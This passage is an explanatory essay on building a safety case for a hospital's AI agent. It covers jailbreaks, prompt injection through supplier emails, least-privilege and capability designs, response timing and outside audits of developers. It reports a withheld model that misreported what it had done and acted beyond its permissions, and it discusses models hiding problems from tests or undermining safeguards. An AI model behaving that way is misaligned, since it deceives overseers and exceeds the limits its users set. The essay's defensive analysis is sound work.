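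OpenAI makes a more modest claim in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. It describes the model as "significantly more robust than its predecessors" against jailbreaks, which are messages meant to get around a model's safeguards, and cites its own and outsiders' tests as evidence. Tests can support this comparison, at least for the attacks the testers used. But the hospital needs to know whether the model is robust enough for a particular job, and even a model ten times as robust as its predecessor may fail if an attacker sends enough emails.

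### When a failed test is enough

A failed test can be reason enough to withhold a system, even when a pass would have done little to justify releasing it. In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal, in an interview that thezvi quotes, that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

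OpenAI did not need to know how often the model would do this in a hospital, or to prove that its test cases were representative. It already had a model in service, and the tests gave it good reason to think the replacement was less trustworthy.

The company still had to choose how much misconduct to accept. It had released GPT-6 Astra even though AISI had found that this model, too, sometimes went out of scope. Before seeing any results, a hospital should therefore write down which ones would stop a deployment, because it has less reason to be lenient at that point.

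OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. If one of them passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, training could have fixed the problem or only taught the model to hide it, which Karnofsky calls the Lance Armstrong problem. OpenAI will therefore also need new tests that played no part in the training.

### Making less depend on the agent

The filter cut the number of clean trials the hospital needed from 1.3 million to 1,400. The hospital could depend on the agent even less by taking away the administrator's password.

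Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking an agent to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site where programmers manage their code. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else there. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the system must work out new permissions from an English sentence while the agent's memory contains text written by strangers. Clearing the memory first is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned.

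This is harder for an agent that investigates unforeseen faults. When the hospital's label printers stop, nobody knows at first whether the agent will need to check the printers, the pharmacy database or last night's update.

Another approach is to separate instructions from data. A language model receives both as text, so an agent can end up following instructions in an email it was only supposed to read. In designs such as CaMeL and FIDES, which Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, the agent first writes a short program for its task, and ordinary software can then analyse where the program sends information. Say a technician asks the agent to order the spare part named in a supplier's email. The agent writes a program that finds the part number and puts it in an order form. If the agent writes the program before it reads the email, and nothing in the email can change the program, a hijacked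 supplier could still cause the hospital to order the wrong part but couldn't add a step that opens remote access.

But some instructions have to come from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, which necessarily changes what the agent does. They compare this to web pages, which load and run programs from elsewhere. A browser can usually identify the address a program came from and confine the program accordingly, whereas an agent often cannot tell where an instruction came from and has no equally dependable way to confine its effects. A plan fixed in advance would protect the hospital agent during routine work, but might stop it from following a manufacturer's genuine emergency notice.

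### Handing out permissions one at a time

In most computer systems, a program can use whatever its user can use. If the agent logs in as an administrator, every program it starts has an administrator's powers. In capability-based security, a program can use only the capabilities that someone has given it. A capability is an unforgeable reference to one thing, such as a file or a connection, that also carries the permission to use it.

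The hospital could give its agent a capability to install updates on one scanner. If a forged email persuaded the agent to try to open remote access, the attempt would fail because the agent would have no capability to do so. The hospital would then need to show that the software managing the capabilities works correctly, rather than that no message can manipulate the agent into trying. Correctness is much easier to prove for a small kernel such as seL4 than for a neural network.

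Peterson and colleagues make a broader case for this approach, arguing that confining the first AGI would not be enough because knowledge of how to build one would spread and some people would release theirs. The only limits on those AGIs would then be rules enforced by other systems, and that enforcement would be only as secure as the computers it ran on. A world safe against AGI would therefore already have to be safe against ordinary cyberattacks.

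They say that most of the necessary techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, and blame slow adoption on the trillions of dollars invested in software with insecure foundations. They don't expect a disaster to change this, because organisations tend to respond to a major breach by spending more on established methods. An emergency seems a bad time to try methods that are not yet accepted practice. They would replace old systems gradually, just as personal computers first complemented mainframes and later displaced them. They would start with the software that runs the US electricity grid, where estimates of the damage from an attack reached $1 trillion.

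Their argument about adoption is convincing, but capabilities, like seL4's compartments, leave the hospital dependent on the agent's judgement in using whatever it holds.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain why that judgement is a poor foundation for a proof. Security engineers try to identify a trusted computing base, the small set of parts on which a system's protection depends. For example, a processor setting can mark an area of memory as data, so that the processor never runs its contents as a program. This guarantee is useful because it always holds. If it held 99% of the time, an attacker could look for the remaining 1%. In an AI agent, the model itself becomes part of the trusted base, and a model trained never to do something obeys only with some probability, which varies with the input. Christodorescu and colleagues believe that building provable defences on such a base is "challenging—perhaps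 impossible".

Freivalds' check is random, yet its error limit holds for every input, so randomness alone is not the obstacle. Christodorescu and colleagues' conclusion is a judgement about current models, not a theorem. It leaves room for proofs about the parts outside the model, so they recommend combining a more resistant model with fixed controls around it.

### Can a defender with few privileges still defend?

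Developers are trying to combine capable AI defenders with tight permissions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. The company has also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when nobody is using them.

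The agent can do much of the work of defending the hospital with few permissions. It needs to read logs to notice an intruder, but it doesn't need to change anything. It can look for flaws in the pharmacy software by working on a copy with invented patients. It needs to add and restore backups to help with recovery, but the hospital can withhold permission to delete them.

Stopping an attack is more difficult, because the attack can spread while the system waits for permission. If malware doubles the number of infected machines every ten minutes, there will be eight times as many by the time a technician takes half an hour to approve a response. OpenAI's timetable for its training systems allows up to 30 minutes to raise an alert about a serious concern and another 30 to rule out a false alarm. In that hour, the number of machines infected by the same malware would grow 64-fold.

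OpenAI's rule is to pause the activity if staff cannot rule out a real problem in time. This suits a training run, where a pause delays the work and costs money. The hospital cannot apply the same rule everywhere, since pausing a pump controller may be what the attacker wants.

A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent take reversible actions without asking. It might be allowed to disconnect any office computer for fifteen minutes but need a technician's approval for anything attached to a patient. An attacker who deceived the agent could then interrupt some office work. The agent could respond within seconds if the malware spread only through offices.

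The compromise fails when an intruder reaches the pumps at three in the morning. The technician on duty may understand the attack less well than the agent does, and would have to grant the extra permissions based largely on what the agent reports. An attacker could also stage an emergency to get those permissions granted. Restricting the agent therefore hurts the hospital most in the kind of emergency for which it wanted general problem-solving ability.

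### Who checks the developers?

The hospital would have to get much of the evidence for its safety case from the developer, including how the developer trained the model and how often the model recognised that it was being tested. The hospital cannot check this evidence itself.

Six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page, voluntary accord that provides for controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, and outside audits or evaluations. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials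 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date.

OpenAI's first arrangements give some idea of what outsiders may see. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, which studies and evaluates AI systems, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether training rewards models for undermining safeguards and whether the models' reasoning would reveal an attempt. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and have access to safety case documents.

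Such access could help a hospital considerably, because these assessors can examine training records and unreleased models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

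Apollo can explain publicly how these limits and any redactions affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. He adds that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This matters to anyone relying on a safety case, because a monitor offers no protection if staff ignore its alerts.

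Evaluators can also lack time and independence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days to examine Astra before release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a separate business promoting the use of Anthropic's products. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that its free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

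Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that only legal requirements would change the balance of power between developers and evaluators. NPR added that no law yet required outside evaluations. Illinois does have an audit law, but audits under it don't begin until 2028. Until then, a hospital that wants independent evidence depends largely on what developers volunteer.

An audit also needs something reliable to measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, lists two research priorities that would help. One is metrology, the science of measurement, which would make risk assessments precise and repeatable and so reduce the need for large safety margins. The other is secure infrastructure that lets outsiders examine a model thoroughly without being able to steal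 it. The document also warns that evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results after simple changes to the experimental design. If two independent auditors reach opposite conclusions about the hospital's agent for this reason, the hospital cannot use their independence to decide which of them to believe.

OpenAI's latest proposal depends on solving this problem. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The levels would be set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning.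 OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
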